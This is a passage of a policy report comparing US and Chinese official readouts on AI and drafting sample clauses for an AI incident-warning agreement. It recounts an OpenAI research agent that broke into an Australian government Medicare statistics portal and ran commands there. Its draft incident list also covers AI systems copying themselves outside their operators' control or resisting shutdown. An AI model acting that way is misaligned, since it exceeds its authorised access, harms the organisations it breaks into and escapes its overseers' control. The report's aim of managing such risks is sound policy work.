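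The stated basis of the relationship also changed. In May the White House described it as "fairness and reciprocity". In September both governments wrote "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026) presented the change as new substance the two sides had added during Xi's visit. Under Wang's definition of stability, "respect" covers China's political system and its core interests, above all Taiwan, while an American reader would take the word as ordinary courtesy.

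Washington seems to have been less attached to the new word. The White House titled its September fact sheet with the phrase "a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship", though the text used all three terms. In November Bessent spoke of "balance and reciprocity", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), while Xi repeated the three-part version in Shenzhen. Bessent may have been avoiding "respect" on purpose, or just talking about trade. Because the phrase is not in a joint communiqué, each official can paraphrase or shorten it without visibly departing from an agreed text.

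If Beijing regards the AI dialogue as part of a relationship founded on respect for its core interests, it may suspend the dialogue after an American arms sale to Taiwan. This is only a possibility, since neither government has published such a condition. A pair of readouts cannot address it, though a without-prejudice clause could have.

### Washington, September 2026: the same sentences with different nouns

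Xi's state visit produced the closest match between the two accounts. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September that the teams preparing the summit had discussed AI during their trade consultations. Those discussions probably explain why both governments then wrote of the "next" exchange under a dialogue they had only just established.

According to the White House fact sheet, quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" and agreed on "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Point 7 of the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) has the same sentences in the same order, with "AI" in place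 of "SI" throughout.

The two texts are too similar for the governments to have written them independently. Either the delegations had agreed on the wording and each substituted its own noun, or Chinese officials adapted the American text, which went online about seven hours before the ministry's English version. Either way, the Chinese side saw the word "SI" and chose not to use it.

Elsewhere in the two lists, the governments used different wording where their positions diverged. The White House reported agreement that Iran "can never have a nuclear weapon". China's version was that Iran "should honor its commitment to not developing nuclear weapons", which treats the commitment as one Iran has already made. Each list also has items that suited its own audience. The American list includes Chinese imports of at least 10 million tonnes of US coal in each of the next two years. China's eight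 points include two giant pandas for the Atlanta zoo and the wartime alliance against Japan and Germany, but not Taiwan.

### Did Beijing agree to say "super intelligence"?

The White House also announced that the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported. Trump prefers the new term because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound "fake", and he has said that all US documents will use "super intelligence". None of China's eight points mentions such an agreement.

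A reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about the term on 26 September. According to Xinhua, the spokesperson said that China attached importance to the American position and respected the American wording. The spokesperson added that the technology was still developing and that all parties could discuss the matter in depth and "seek consensus".

The answer is constructively ambiguous. An American official can take "respects" as acceptance, while a Chinese official can point out that respecting a guest's choice of words doesn't mean adopting it, and that seeking a consensus implies there isn't one yet. The spokesperson neither confirmed the White House's claim nor contradicted it, which would have embarrassed Trump a day after the visit.

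The term for AI that Chinese accounts attribute to Trump has since changed. In Beijing's version of the White House talks on 24 September, as quoted by the Russian state agency Sputnik, Trump says that *rengong zhineng* (人工智能), the ordinary Chinese term for AI, concerns the future of humanity. In Xinhua's Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting two months later, Xi speaks of *rengong zhineng* and Trump of *chaoji zhineng* (超级智能), "super intelligence". Trump may have used different words on the two occasions. But the later account follows what the spokesperson's answer implied, attributing the American term to Trump and the Chinese one to Xi. Chinese officials have in effect used attribution, the method of the Shanghai Communiqué, in a text that Washington did not have to approve.

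Two governments can use different names for a technology without much trouble as long as both names refer to the same thing. They probably do here, given how closely the sentences match. But "super intelligence" also has an older meaning, AI far beyond human ability, and a government that wanted to avoid reporting an accident could argue that the system involved was not that advanced. Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) observed in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which events would call for using the channel or what notice each side would give.

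### "By" November or "in" November

The two accounts also give different times for the next exchange. The White House expected it "by November 2026" and the Chinese ministry "in November 2026". An October meeting would have fit only the American wording. A strict reader of the American text could have called a meeting on 30 November late, though it would have fit the Chinese wording. Sputnik's Chinese translation of the White House text made the deadline stricter by changing "by November" to "before November".

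This may well be a slip, or it may reflect uncertainty in Washington about the date. The difference between "by" and "in" was harmless in this case, but it would matter in a duty to report by or in a given hour.

Chinese officials had plans for the session. *Yuyuan Tantian*, a social media account run by Chinese state media, interviewed people on both sides for *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November US-China AI dialogue will discuss"). Someone involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side explained that time had been very short in September, so the two governments planned to take up specific questions in November. The article suggests three subjects:

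- The governments would develop a common classification of AI risks, including what counts as a major risk and which behaviour by a model counts as a serious loss of control.
- They would settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen if a government fails to report.
- They would place AI governance in a broader setting in which China participates fully and more countries are heard.

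The article also argues that the incident channel must not remain an oral agreement. The outlet is close to the Chinese government, which suggests that some people in Beijing see the weakness of the September arrangement much as American commentators do. The third subject is closer to Beijing's usual diplomatic aims, and Washington would be less likely to welcome it.

It is unclear whether the November round took place. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The ministry's spokesperson, Mao Ning, referred the question to the "competent authorities", Beijing Daily reported. Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. On 24 November Caixin, a Chinese business publication, ran an opinion article by Gilad Abiri with a caption that still described the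 next session as due that month. Abiri proposed that the governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

The word "exchange" makes it harder to tell whether the exchange took place. Yonhap took the White House's "next SI exchange" to mean the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. On that reading, it took place on 19 November, when Trump and Xi spoke briefly about AI among many other things. *Yuyuan Tantian* took it to mean a meeting where negotiators would work through definitions and reporting times, so a brief conversation between the presidents would not count. A joint text could have specified who was to meet.

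### Shenzhen, November 2026: a claim from one side

The day after the summit, Bessent told the American broadcaster CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, and called this one of the main achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Bessent describing the agreement in three ways:

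- Humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- SI should not be autonomous in "major military actions".
- No "major military operation" should start without a human being involved.

These versions would restrict armed forces to very different degrees. Suppose a ship's defence system uses AI to shoot down incoming missiles without waiting for an officer. The first version would forbid this. The second and third might permit it, depending on whether shooting down a missile is a major action. Under the third, once a human has approved an operation, AI could apparently make every later decision in it. Bessent was speaking on television, not drafting an agreement, so it would be unfair to read too much into each word. But without a published text, his words are the best American evidence of what the presidents agreed.

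The Chinese account does not contain the agreement. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), which carries Xinhua's English version, Xi says the two countries should guard against the security risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Trump calls for cooperation in farm products, energy and super intelligence. The account does not mention military decisions, and it presents the sentence on human control as Xi's view, not as something the two leaders agreed on. According to Xinhua, the two sides did agree to draw up an action plan for their relationship of strategic stability.

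At least three explanations fit this evidence. Bessent may have presented Xi's general remark, which Xi had also made in July, as a military commitment. The presidents may have agreed on the military point privately, and Beijing preferred not to publish it. Or Chinese officials may have thought "under human control" covered military decisions and seen no need to mention them. The rare earths case is a reason to treat Bessent's claim cautiously, though the AI dialogue in May is a reason not to dismiss it. Until Beijing publishes something on the subject, the Lima sentence about nuclear weapons remains the broadest military commitment on AI that both governments have put in writing.

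Bessent insisted that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, he said American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, and he defended new restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips. Both governments may well want humans to approve major attacks while competing over everything else.

The next opportunity for an agreed text is the G20 leaders' summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026. Reuters expected tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce to come up there, but did not mention AI.

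### Why these are not parallel statements

Unlike the separate paragraphs of the Shanghai Communiqué, the AI accounts of 2024 to 2026 are unilateral readouts, because neither government has shown that it accepted the other's text. The September sentences come closest to an exception. If the delegations did agree on everything except the noun, one paragraph of each readout was negotiated. But the same White House fact sheet also includes a claim about the technology's name that the Chinese ministry did not endorse.

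A government's readout can also state the other side's position. According to Xinhua, Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the United States "does not support 'Taiwan independence'". The sentence may be accurate, but Chinese officials chose it, translated it and decided what to put around it. Kissinger and Qiao had bargained word by word over Taiwan. In parallel statements, American drafters would have written Trump's position.

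Washington and Beijing have both published three shared understandings: human control over the use of nuclear weapons, a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for incidents. Neither the agreement on terminology nor Bessent's military commitment appears in both governments' accounts. Diplomats will find it more useful to quote the rival's own version, because Beijing would find it hard to disown a sentence on its foreign ministry's website.

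The harder loss is that nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether a difference was intended. The evidence varies from case to case.

| Difference | Was it deliberate? |
|---|---|
| "SI" or "AI" | Almost certainly, since the surrounding words match and Beijing has explained its position |
| "By" or "in" November | Unknown; it could be a drafting slip |
| Iran "can never have" a weapon or "should honor its commitment" | Probably, since Beijing was also more cautious than Washington on Iran in May |
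| Military decisions, reported only by Bessent | Unknown; Beijing may disagree, may prefer silence, or may think its general wording sufficient |

Unlike the two readings of a constructively ambiguous clause, two readouts can differ without anyone noticing beforehand. An official in Washington who reads "in November" on the Chinese website can't know whether to prepare for a meeting or ask for a correction.

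Publishing separate accounts also benefited both governments. Bessent raised the incident channel at talks on the weekend before the summit, and both governments had announced it within a week. A joint communiqué would have needed a common name for the technology, and Trump and Xi might have spent that week negotiating one. Separate accounts let Trump announce that the world's two leading AI powers had adopted his term, while Chinese officials kept using theirs. They also kept most values language out of the AI passages, since neither side had reason to dispute the other's preamble. The accounts became more similar between May and September, which suggests that a pair of readouts can serve as an easy first draft.

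I think that was a reasonable bargain for a first announcement, but it gets worse the longer the governments rely on it, because an incident channel needs details that a readout does not provide. According to China's September list, the two countries' militaries have agreed to conclude a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Both governments evidently see the value of an agreed text when ships and aircraft might collide. Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026) describes three-way agreements on energy and nuclear risks, reached on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, so the leaders are not avoiding agreements in general.

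A written agreement might not have saved the Geneva channel. A president can drop a dialogue more easily when it produces only readouts and no document commits the country to a second meeting, but Trump also left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which had a long and detailed text. The Geneva talks also had little time to become useful, since the only meeting took place eight months before the administration changed. Officials who have never exchanged a warning through a channel will not miss it much. The September channel has more time, since the next US presidential term begins in January 2029. It is more likely to survive if officials on both sides have by then used it often enough to want to keep it.

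## An AI incident agreement drafted clause by clause

The September announcements leave out most of what an official on duty would need to know. According to EconoTimes, Bessent has described the new channel as a way for either government to tell the other quickly about a serious incident involving its models. The same article cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries have no shared criteria for when to send a warning. Trying to write those criteria is one way to test Premise 4, that negotiators can keep ambiguity out of the duties.

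The indented clauses below are illustrations written for this report, and no government has proposed them. They use "shall", as treaties do, but the same content would work with "will" in a political commitment.

### Two nuclear precedents

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (U.S. Department of State, 1971) in September 1971, while they were negotiating limits on their missiles. It requires each side to notify the other immediately of any "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. Each side must also report unidentified objects on its missile warning systems, and signs of interference with those systems, if these could create the same risk. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, a government may send a warning when "in its view"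 the risk of war justifies one. Urgent messages go over the hot line.

The second precedent is the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. Governments negotiated it in four months after the Chernobyl disaster, and it has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. The text (Centre for International Law, *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, 1986) lists the facilities and activities it covers, such as reactors, waste plants and the transport of nuclear fuel. This list is fairly exact, but the threshold for a warning is vague. A state must notify others "forthwith" if an accident has caused, or may cause, a release across a border that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The convention doesn't define "significance", so a government whose reactor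 leaks a little can argue that the amount doesn't matter to its neighbours.

The loose wording does less harm because radiation is easy to detect. A Swedish power station detected the Chernobyl fallout two days after the explosion, before Moscow had announced anything. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign network may leave traces only in the victim's logs, and those logs may not show whose agent it was. The victim therefore depends more on the warning, and a government that wants to stay silent gains more from a vague threshold.

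The 1986 list also leaves out nuclear weapons, though states "may" report weapons accidents. India complained about the omission at the signing. In the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006), the lawyer Berthold Moser calls it regrettable and attributes it to nuclear-armed states' unwillingness to accept international rules for their military sector. An AI agreement would meet the same resistance over military and intelligence work.

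### The preamble and the separate positions

> *Recognizing* that an AI system can break into computers in another country although no government intended it, and that the government affected may take this for an attack,
>
> *Wishing* to give each other the facts before either responds,

An interest-based preamble fits here because each government could assert both paragraphs on its own behalf. The 1971 agreement opened similarly, by citing the devastation that nuclear war would bring. If the preamble instead called for "AI that reflects democratic values" or "AI for a shared future", one side would refuse it, or would accept it and later have the other side quote it back.

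Drafters can also go too far in describing a danger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI development. In it, the parties declare themselves "alarmed by the prospect" that artificial superintelligence "would lead to the deaths of all people". The declaration contains no political ideal, but it commits both governments to a prediction that neither has made. That prediction suits the treaty, because governments would hardly accept such severe restrictions unless they believed it, but they don't need to believe it to agree to warn each other about break-ins.

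> The Chinese side stated that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. The American side stated that AI develops best when private companies lead and cooperate with government voluntarily. Neither statement affects the meaning of any duty in this agreement.

Parallel statements let each government put its own position on record, and the last sentence stops lawyers from using either statement to interpret a duty. A joint sentence that AI must remain under human control would be riskier, because Beijing may extend "control" to a chatbot's political answers, and that reading could affect what each side has to report. Negotiators in a hurry could leave out the separate statements, since the 1971 and 1986 texts had none.

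### Defining an AI incident

> "Covered system" means software in which a trained model chooses the steps for carrying out a task. The American side calls such software super intelligence, and the Chinese side calls it artificial intelligence.

Attributing each term to the government that uses it settles the dispute over the name without either government adopting the other's term. If the clause used only the American term, a government could excuse a failure to warn by saying that the system was not intelligent enough to fit it. The definition is broad, but this does little harm because the duty to warn depends on what the software has done, such as breaking into a hospital's computers. Scher and colleagues concede that their own definition of AI may be too broad because it could include a spellchecker, but a spellchecker would not do anything that requires a warning.

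> "Serious AI incident" means one of these events and no other:
>
> (a) a covered system runs commands on a computer on the other side's networks, or copies non-public data from it, without permission from the organization that operates the computer, if that organization is a public body or provides power, water, transport, health care, banking or communications;
>
> (b) a covered system copies the files needed to run it to a computer outside its operator's control;
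>
> (c) a covered system keeps running for more than one hour after its operator has tried to shut it down.
>
> An event that a government ordered is not a serious AI incident.

This clause needs exact wording, so none of the four devices belongs in it. Politicians can still say "serious AI incident" in speeches, because the list determines what the phrase means in the agreement. Constructive ambiguity here could lead to a dispute about a warning in the middle of a crisis, when a dispute would do the most harm.

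The last sentence is there because the United States and China spy on each other's networks, and neither would sign a promise to announce its own operations. The 1971 agreement had a similar limit, since its main duty covered accidental, unauthorized and unexplained events, not deliberate attacks. A government could hardly cite the exception to justify its silence, because it would have to admit to an attack. It could more easily call a spying operation an accident after being caught. No definition can prevent that lie, but a government that tells it will have to supply details that the victim can check against its own logs.

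A closed list also leaves out events that worry both Washington and Beijing, such as terrorists using AI to make a biological weapon. This one would be hard to include because experts can disagree about whether a chatbot's answer gave someone real help, and a report explaining why it did might itself be dangerous. The drafters could follow the 1986 convention and add that either side "may" report other events. Vague wording does no harm in that sentence because it doesn't require either side to do anything.

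Both governments need to send engineers to the talks to write such a list. MacCarthy and Schonander recall that in Geneva in 2024 the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials, and the talks drifted into politics and trade.

### One incident and two triggers

In 2026, OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, caused an incident that shows what difference the wording would make. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages that the Australian government gave to parliament.

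Early on 19 June, an agent that OpenAI was using internally, without the usual safeguards, was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. By 12 August OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident, which it found while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. On 10 September the company reported it to Services Australia by emailing an address meant for tips from the public. According to the email, the agent had made the server carry out instructions, read parts of its internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or deleted anything.

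Australia's prime minister called the breach "obviously unacceptable" (Gulf News, *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach 'obviously unacceptable'*, 2026), and OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

Now suppose the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry and a warning agreement had been in force. A loose trigger, close to Bessent's description, might read, "Each side shall promptly notify the other of any serious incident involving its models." The exact version uses the list above:

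> Whenever a covered system operated by a person or organization under one side's jurisdiction causes a serious AI incident, that side shall notify the other. The duty begins when the operator, the developer or a government agency first records evidence of the incident.

| Question | Loose trigger | Exact trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Did the event require a warning? | Washington could say no, because the agent took no patients' records and did no damage. Beijing could say yes, because foreign software ran commands on a government server. | Yes, because the agent ran commands on a public body's computer without permission. |
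| Whose knowledge counts? | Washington could say that it knew nothing until the company told it. | OpenAI's own record starts the clock. |
| When was the warning due? | "Promptly" could mean after OpenAI had finished its inquiries. | With a 24-hour deadline, by 13 August. |

Under the loose trigger, Washington could deny in good faith that it owed a warning, and Beijing could just as sincerely believe that Washington had hidden an attack. Washington would have been four weeks late under the exact trigger, and OpenAI's own email would have proved most of the case against it.

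The exact wording still leaves room for argument. The agent got in through a public interface, so a lawyer could claim that the operator had allowed its instructions. The drafters should therefore add that a faulty or open interface is not permission. Nobody would have broken the agreement by not reporting the break-in between June and August, because it hadn't yet been noticed. The trigger could also produce too many warnings. If a company reviewed billions of runs and found hundreds of trivial intrusions, it would have to report each one that touched a listed kind of organization, and officials might stop reading the reports carefully.

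The two sides could also disagree about the words "involving its models". MacCarthy and Schonander point out that almost all Chinese models are open source. If someone in Brazil used a Chinese model to break into an American bank, the loose trigger could make Beijing responsible for an event it could not have known about. American companies keep many of their best models on their own servers, so the same words would place a much lighter burden on Washington. The exact trigger ties the duty to whoever operates the system. Similarly, the 1986 convention makes a state responsible for facilities under its jurisdiction or control, and Moser notes that this applies whether the government or a private company owns them.

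If a company's knowledge of an incident were enough to start the reporting deadline, the United States would have to change the most. Washington would need a way to make developers report incidents to it within hours, and federal arrangements for testing models are mostly voluntary. Some states have begun to require reports. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a California law requiring reports within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and a New York law with a 72-hour deadline for safety incidents. The California deadline would not have applied to the Medicare break-in, which put nobody's life at risk. If the White House refused to impose a reporting duty, the drafters would have to start the deadline when the government learns of an incident. A company could then keep quiet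 for a month, as OpenAI did, without putting Washington in breach.

### The warning itself

> The notice shall reach the other side's contact point within one hour if the system is still active on that side's networks, and within 24 hours otherwise. It shall state when the incident began, which computers it affected, what the system did there, whether the system is still active, and what its operator has done to stop it. A side that does not know one of these facts shall say so and send the fact within 24 hours of learning it. Each side shall staff its contact point at all times, acknowledge every notice within one hour, and send a test message each week. A notice is not an admission of legal responsibility.

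The 1971 and 1986 texts require warnings "immediately" and "forthwith", which are strong words but set no deadline. A deadline in hours would be definite, and it would avoid the arguments about time zones, weekends and holidays that "by the next working day" would cause. A single deadline of 24 hours would be too slow for an intrusion in progress, because the victim might retaliate before the warning arrived. Yet even 24 hours is demanding by current standards. According to Zhang and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for serious cybersecurity breaches.

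A very short deadline will produce incomplete warnings, so the clause allows for gaps. The 1986 convention does the same by requiring only information "as then available" to the state. The sentence about legal responsibility follows a principle in the European code and is meant to make lawyers less likely to delay a warning while they work out who might sue.

The Australian case also shows why the text has to name the recipient. OpenAI's email sat unread for almost 36 hours until staff made their daily check of the inbox. They began to verify the report only after the weekend. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, also singles out the use of a general email address. The 1986 convention requires contact points that are "available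 continuously".

The clause does not require the sender to explain how the system got in. A Chinese ministry would want that information to repair the flaw, but the same flaw might exist in American hospitals, and Washington would probably want to fix it there first. The drafters could set a later deadline for the explanation, perhaps seven days. They could also let the sender mark it as confidential, as the 1986 convention does.

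### What each side could check

A government can show that the other side broke an agreement only if the duty refers to facts that leave evidence. If Beijing finds commands from an American agent in a hospital's logs, it can check whether they came before or after Washington's warning, but no log records whether the incident was "serious".

Under the exact trigger, the receiving side can check whether the event took place on its own computers and when the warning arrived, but it can't easily check when the operator first recorded the evidence. The date of 12 August is public because OpenAI disclosed when it found the break-in. But a company that feared a penalty might backdate its records or avoid writing anything down. The receiving side can check even less about a system that ignores a shutdown command inside a laboratory. That part of the list relies on honesty, or on what each government's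 intelligence services can learn.

Scher and colleagues had the same problem on a larger scale. Their draft defines artificial superintelligence as an AI able to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Inspectors can't safely test for that ability, so the draft limits the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, the basic calculations that AI chips perform. It prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires developers to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ and get approval before starting them. It treats unauthorized AI development beyond these limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer's stated purpose.

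An inspector can estimate the largest possible training run from the hardware:

maximum operations = number of chips × operations per chip per second × seconds of use.

One of the standard chips in the draft, Nvidia's H100, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴. An inspector who has counted the chips and knows how long they ran can therefore rule out a run larger than they could have completed in that time, without knowing the developer's intentions.

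Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to limit what a model can do, but that nobody can confidently predict this before training. They therefore accept computation as a proxy, even though better methods let later models do more with the same amount. They also argue that numerical caps prevent disputes about qualitative language, and cite the 1974 treaty that limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. But in the 1980s the Reagan administration accused Moscow of probably exceeding that limit, and experts disagreed about how to estimate the size of an explosion from seismic waves. A numerical cap can still lead to disputes about measurement, but evidence can settle those, at least in principle. The two governments ratified the treaty in 1990, after they had agreed on better ways to measure explosions.

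A warning agreement should not use the amount of computation as its trigger, because the size of a training run does not show whether the system later broke into a ministry's computers. The draft would also make developers hand over all their training code and require both American and Chinese inspectors to approve each monitored run. A warning agreement does not need such intrusive checks, because the victim of a break-in already has much of the evidence on its own computer.

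### Taiwan and the without-prejudice clause

> Nothing in this agreement, and no notice, reply or meeting under it, supports or weakens either side's position on the status of Taiwan or on how a state should govern AI. A side's networks are those that its own regulators supervise.

The first sentence follows the Antarctic model by covering later conduct as well as the text. It protects both governments' positions, but an official couldn't use it to decide what to do when an American agent breaks into a hospital in Taipei. If the trigger referred to computers "in the other side's territory", Beijing would say that Washington had to warn it, and Washington would disagree. The duty to warn would then be ambiguous about Taiwan, which premise 4 forbids.

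The second sentence keeps it out by using a factual test. Chinese regulators do not supervise Taiwan's networks, so Washington would have no duty to call Beijing about the hospital. Beijing might still refuse the sentence, because it describes a limit on Chinese authority that Chinese officials dislike putting in writing. If so, the drafters could exclude incidents in Taiwan through an oral understanding, like the one on recognition in 1963, but they would lose the clarity of a written rule.

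Taiwan would need its own arrangement in either case, particularly because it makes most of the world's AI chips. Scher and colleagues point to its position under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan is not a party, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it accepts international inspections under a separate agreement that includes the United States. The United States could exchange AI warnings with Taiwan through a similar separate arrangement.

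### Two languages and the word *anquan*

> The English and Chinese texts are equally authentic. If they differ on whether an event requires a notice, the side responsible for the system shall send one.

The 1971 agreement has equally authentic English and Russian texts, and the 1986 convention has authentic texts in six languages, including Chinese. Translators can therefore borrow some vocabulary from a text both governments know. If the two versions had equal authority and there were no other rule, each side could rely on its own, as happened with "assurances" and "guarantees" in the Budapest Memorandum. Making one language prevail would favor the side that speaks it. Under the clause above, a translation mistake would at worst lead to an unnecessary warning.

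No rule about languages can resolve a dispute between the two governments over a word's political meaning. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". Three Chinese documents use it in their titles, which Zhang and colleagues give in English as an "AI Safety Governance Framework", guidelines for the "Security of Generative AI Services" and "Basic Security Requirements" for such services. An American who hears "AI safety" may think of a system that escapes its operators, while a Chinese official may also think of threats to the state, including political ones.

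Chinese rules reflect the wider meaning. The security assessments Beijing requires before release cover core socialist values, and a 2025 national standard lists 31 categories of risk, including content safety, discrimination and reliability. An agreement to report "serious AI safety incidents" would therefore give Beijing grounds to complain that an American chatbot had told Chinese users about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. If Washington had signed the Chinese text, Beijing could add that the United States had accepted political content as a matter of AI safety.

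The word "safety" is political in Washington too. In 2025, the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The list of events above is meant to avoid the problem, since it does not use "safety", "security" or *anquan*. Three cases show how it works:

- An American agent breaks into a Chinese ministry's website and posts an article about 1989. Washington owes a warning because of the break-in. It has to report which files the agent changed, not whether the article was harmful.
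- The agent posts the same article through an ordinary account on a public forum. Washington owes nothing.
- A chatbot on an American server answers a Chinese user's question about 1989. Washington owes nothing here either, provided that "permission" has one meaning.

The proviso matters because a Chinese official could say that a chatbot not registered with the state was operating "without permission", so the definition specifies permission from the organization that operates the computer. A translator who chose a Chinese word suggesting a government licence could reintroduce the political question.

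A critic in Beijing could still say that the list only looks neutral, because leaving out content adopts the American idea that AI incidents are technical failures and omits the dangers Chinese regulators take most seriously. There is some truth in this, since any list has to leave out somebody's concern. But the break-ins on the list are incidents under Chinese practice too. Zhang and colleagues report that Chinese emergency guidelines, which sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, cover AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models alongside many other concerns. China's national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Washington would also have to leave out something it cares about, the theft of American models, which one analyst cited by MacCarthy and Schonander wanted the talks to cover.

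The other part of the objection is about who staffs the channel. If the Cyberspace Administration staffed the Chinese end, American warnings would go to the office that censors the internet, whatever words the agreement used. A technical body would be a better choice, such as CNCERT, the national computer emergency team, which helped publish the AI safety framework. But CNCERT also answers to the Cyberspace Administration, so the improvement would be modest. Chinese officials could also still describe the agreement at home as cooperation on *anquan*. Washington could not prevent that, but it could point out that the word is not in the text.

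Premise 4 therefore holds for break-ins and escaped systems, because negotiators can describe them in words that engineers in both countries would apply in the same way. It holds less well for biological misuse, where experts would have to judge how much a system had helped. The greater doubt is whether the governments want exact wording, because a loose trigger leaves each free to decide what to disclose. MacCarthy and Schonander would be content with regular exchanges between experts and perhaps a commitment to contact each other when something urgent happens. That would be easier to sign, but it would not help an official decide whether to call Beijing about the Medicare portal.

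### The review date

> The two sides shall review the list of incidents and the deadlines on 1 June 2027 and every six months after that. The existing list stays in force until both sides agree in writing to change it.

An exact list goes out of date faster than a vague one. The 1971 agreement had no time limit and provided for consultations. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms 'Understandings'* reports that the two governments signed a "common understanding" about it through their standing commission in 1985, fourteen years later. AI systems change too quickly for such a gap, and a fixed date for consultations means that neither government has to ask for a meeting and explain why.

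The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would let the head of a technical body change certain limits immediately in an emergency. The change would last thirty days, and the United States and China would both have to approve it for it to continue. That makes sense for a ban, because a new training method could suddenly make the old limit dangerous. A missing item matters less in a warning agreement, since either side can still send a voluntary notice about it.

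Under the clause above, if a review fails, the governments still have the old list and a working telephone line. An agreement that expired unless both sides renewed it would be a worse choice, because either government could withhold renewal over an unrelated dispute, such as an arms sale to Taiwan. Beijing could use the reviews to propose adding political content, and Washington could propose adding model theft, but neither proposal would take effect without the other side's written consent.
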